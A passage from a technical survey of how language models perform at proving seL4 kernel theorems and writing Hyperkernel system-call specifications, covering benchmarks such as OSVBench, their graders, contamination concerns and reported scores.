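4. The system ranks the remaining goals by how likely the model considered the steps that led to them, and continues from the best.
5. If the search fails, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes the most promising goals to automatic provers.

Step 3 avoids a lot of wasted work. In one proof about adding signed machine words, about three-quarters of the 8,445 steps the model proposed led to duplicate or false goals. The automatic tools also contribute a good deal to the overall result, since Sledgehammer alone proves 40.3% of the theorems without a language model.

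Most of the theorems the system proved have short proofs. It proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36% of the lines in the human proofs, so it reduces the work by much less than 77.6%.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write a whole proof at once with an explanation of each step. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, the model proved 341 of 660 theorems (52%) from files that the seL4 project considers important. With five attempts, it proved 37%. Since Isabelle rejects every wrong attempt, repeated guessing takes more computing time but doesn't make the accepted proofs less reliable.

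Zhang and colleagues gave their trained model the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof of each theorem. On a sample of 105 theorems, the model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. The successful proofs were short, averaging about two steps each (670 steps for 341 theorems). The model proved 28% of the theorems about the C code.

The seL4 proofs have been public for years, so contamination is harder to rule out than with Atmosphere. Both teams kept the test theorems out of their own training data, but the models they started from may have already seen them. Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of the successful proofs differ from the human versions. The Mistral-based system also proved about 70% of the theorems from three separate parts of seL4 left out of its additional training. These results are evidence against simple copying, but weaker evidence than a test on an unpublished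 kernel would give, since a model can reword a proof it has seen.

A third method, *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), requires no extra training. It searches existing seL4 proofs for places where the goals changed in a similar way, and gives those fragments to the model as examples. It outperformed earlier methods by up to 26 percentage points. The models tested included GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the result shows that better examples help, but it doesn't measure the limits of current AI systems.

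Much less evidence has been published on how the largest models perform on seL4. The developers of the Mistral-based system asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to prove one theorem, that swapping two capabilities creates no dangling pointers. The human proof has three steps, but both models failed even after several rounds of error messages, and their attempts cited lemmas that don't exist. One theorem is too small a sample for a general conclusion. The xv6 proof, in which agents could run Rocq freely, is better evidence of what large models can do with an interactive prover.

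### Specifications for Hyperkernel's system calls

Grading a specification is harder than grading a proof because no checker can determine whether it matches what people want from a system call. *OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using calls that already have a specification. It contains 245 tasks based on 49 Hyperkernel system calls. For each task, the model receives an English description of the call, its C code, an explanation of Hyperkernel's notation and several worked examples. It must then write the state-machine specification in Python. The C code can contain up to five bugs, such as a missing bounds check or a memory leak, so a model that only translates the code may copy a bug into the specification.

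The grader runs Hyperkernel's verifier on a set of kernel versions with different bugs. Let F be the reference specification and G the one the model wrote. G passes if:

verdict(K, G) = verdict(K, F),  for every kernel version K in the set

Different specifications can produce the same verdict. Suppose F correctly requires a call that closes a file to empty a slot in the descriptor table and reduce the file's reference count by one, but G omits the count. A kernel version with a missing bounds check violates both F and G, so the verdicts match even though G is wrong.

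The correct kernel would expose this error, because it satisfies F but changes a count that G requires to stay the same. More generally, because Hyperkernel specifications are functions, any two that the same kernel K satisfies must agree for each state a and arguments x:

F(a, x) = K(a, x) = G(a, x)

This holds only for states that satisfy the kernel's invariants and the parts of the state that the abstraction relation compares. Li and colleagues describe the versions as kernels with injected bugs, but 49 of the tasks use correct code, so the set may include the correct kernel. If so, the test is strong for Hyperkernel. It would be weaker for a specification like seL4's, which can allow several results. If G omitted a frame condition, the correct kernel would still satisfy G, and only a kernel that violated that condition could reveal the omission.

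The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best of 12 models from 2024 and early 2025 passed 55% of the tasks, GPT-4o passed 39%, and the reasoning model o1 passed only 24%. Bugs in the code made the tasks somewhat harder. DeepSeek-Chat passed 51% of the tasks when the code was correct and 36% to 44% when it contained a bug, depending on the type of bug.

By 2026, Chang and Li had raised the best score to 96.7%, or 237 of 245 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. Their method, BODHI, adds a 519-line guide to the prompt. One rule in the guide covers turning an error check in C into a precondition. For example, if the code returns an error when a process number is invalid, the precondition must require the number to be valid. Another covers Hyperkernel's notation, which uses round brackets to read a map and square brackets to write to it.

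Many of the earlier failures came from this notation. Without the guide, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 122 tasks, 49 of them because of syntax errors. The guide improved the results of all nine models that Chang and Li tested, so the older scores probably understated how well models could describe the calls' behaviour.

However, the 96.7% isn't a clean measure of how well the models write new specifications. Chang and Li wrote the guide after studying Haiku's failures on the benchmark and recurring patterns in the reference specifications. The guide leaves out complete solutions but still contains knowledge taken from the benchmark. Hyperkernel's published specification may also have been in the models' training data. A test on an unpublished kernel with a different notation would show how much of the improvement carries over.

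OSVBench tests only part of the work of writing a specification. People have already chosen the system calls, the abstract state and the general properties that every specification must satisfy, and the model fills in the specification for one call at a time. In the xv6 project, agents were weakest at an earlier step, deciding which abstractions to use.

### Writing the code as well

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can write the kernel itself. VeruSAGE-Bench forbids changes to the code, and OSVBench supplies the code as part of the question. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can divide a project's overall goal into suitable contracts and lemmas while fixing bugs in the code.

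Writing the code and the proof together could make the work easier, because the model can choose a design that suits the verifier, as Hyperkernel's developers did. But it also makes the work harder, because the model no longer receives invariants, lemmas or contracts for internal functions from a human expert, and a failed proof is harder to interpret. Most tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench come from functions that people have already verified, so the model can assume that a proof exists. With new code, the proof may be failing because the code is wrong.

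AI tools contributed to the code and proofs of Keel, the verified checker for eBPF proofs. But Keel's developers also chose the specification, so their work doesn't show how an AI system would perform against a specification that a grader wrote independently.

Without a proof, the main evidence that an AI-written kernel is correct is that it boots and passes tests. These tests can miss faults that appear only over several calls, such as a missing TLB flush. They are weaker evidence if the same AI system wrote them, because the code and the test can contain the same mistake about what a call should do.
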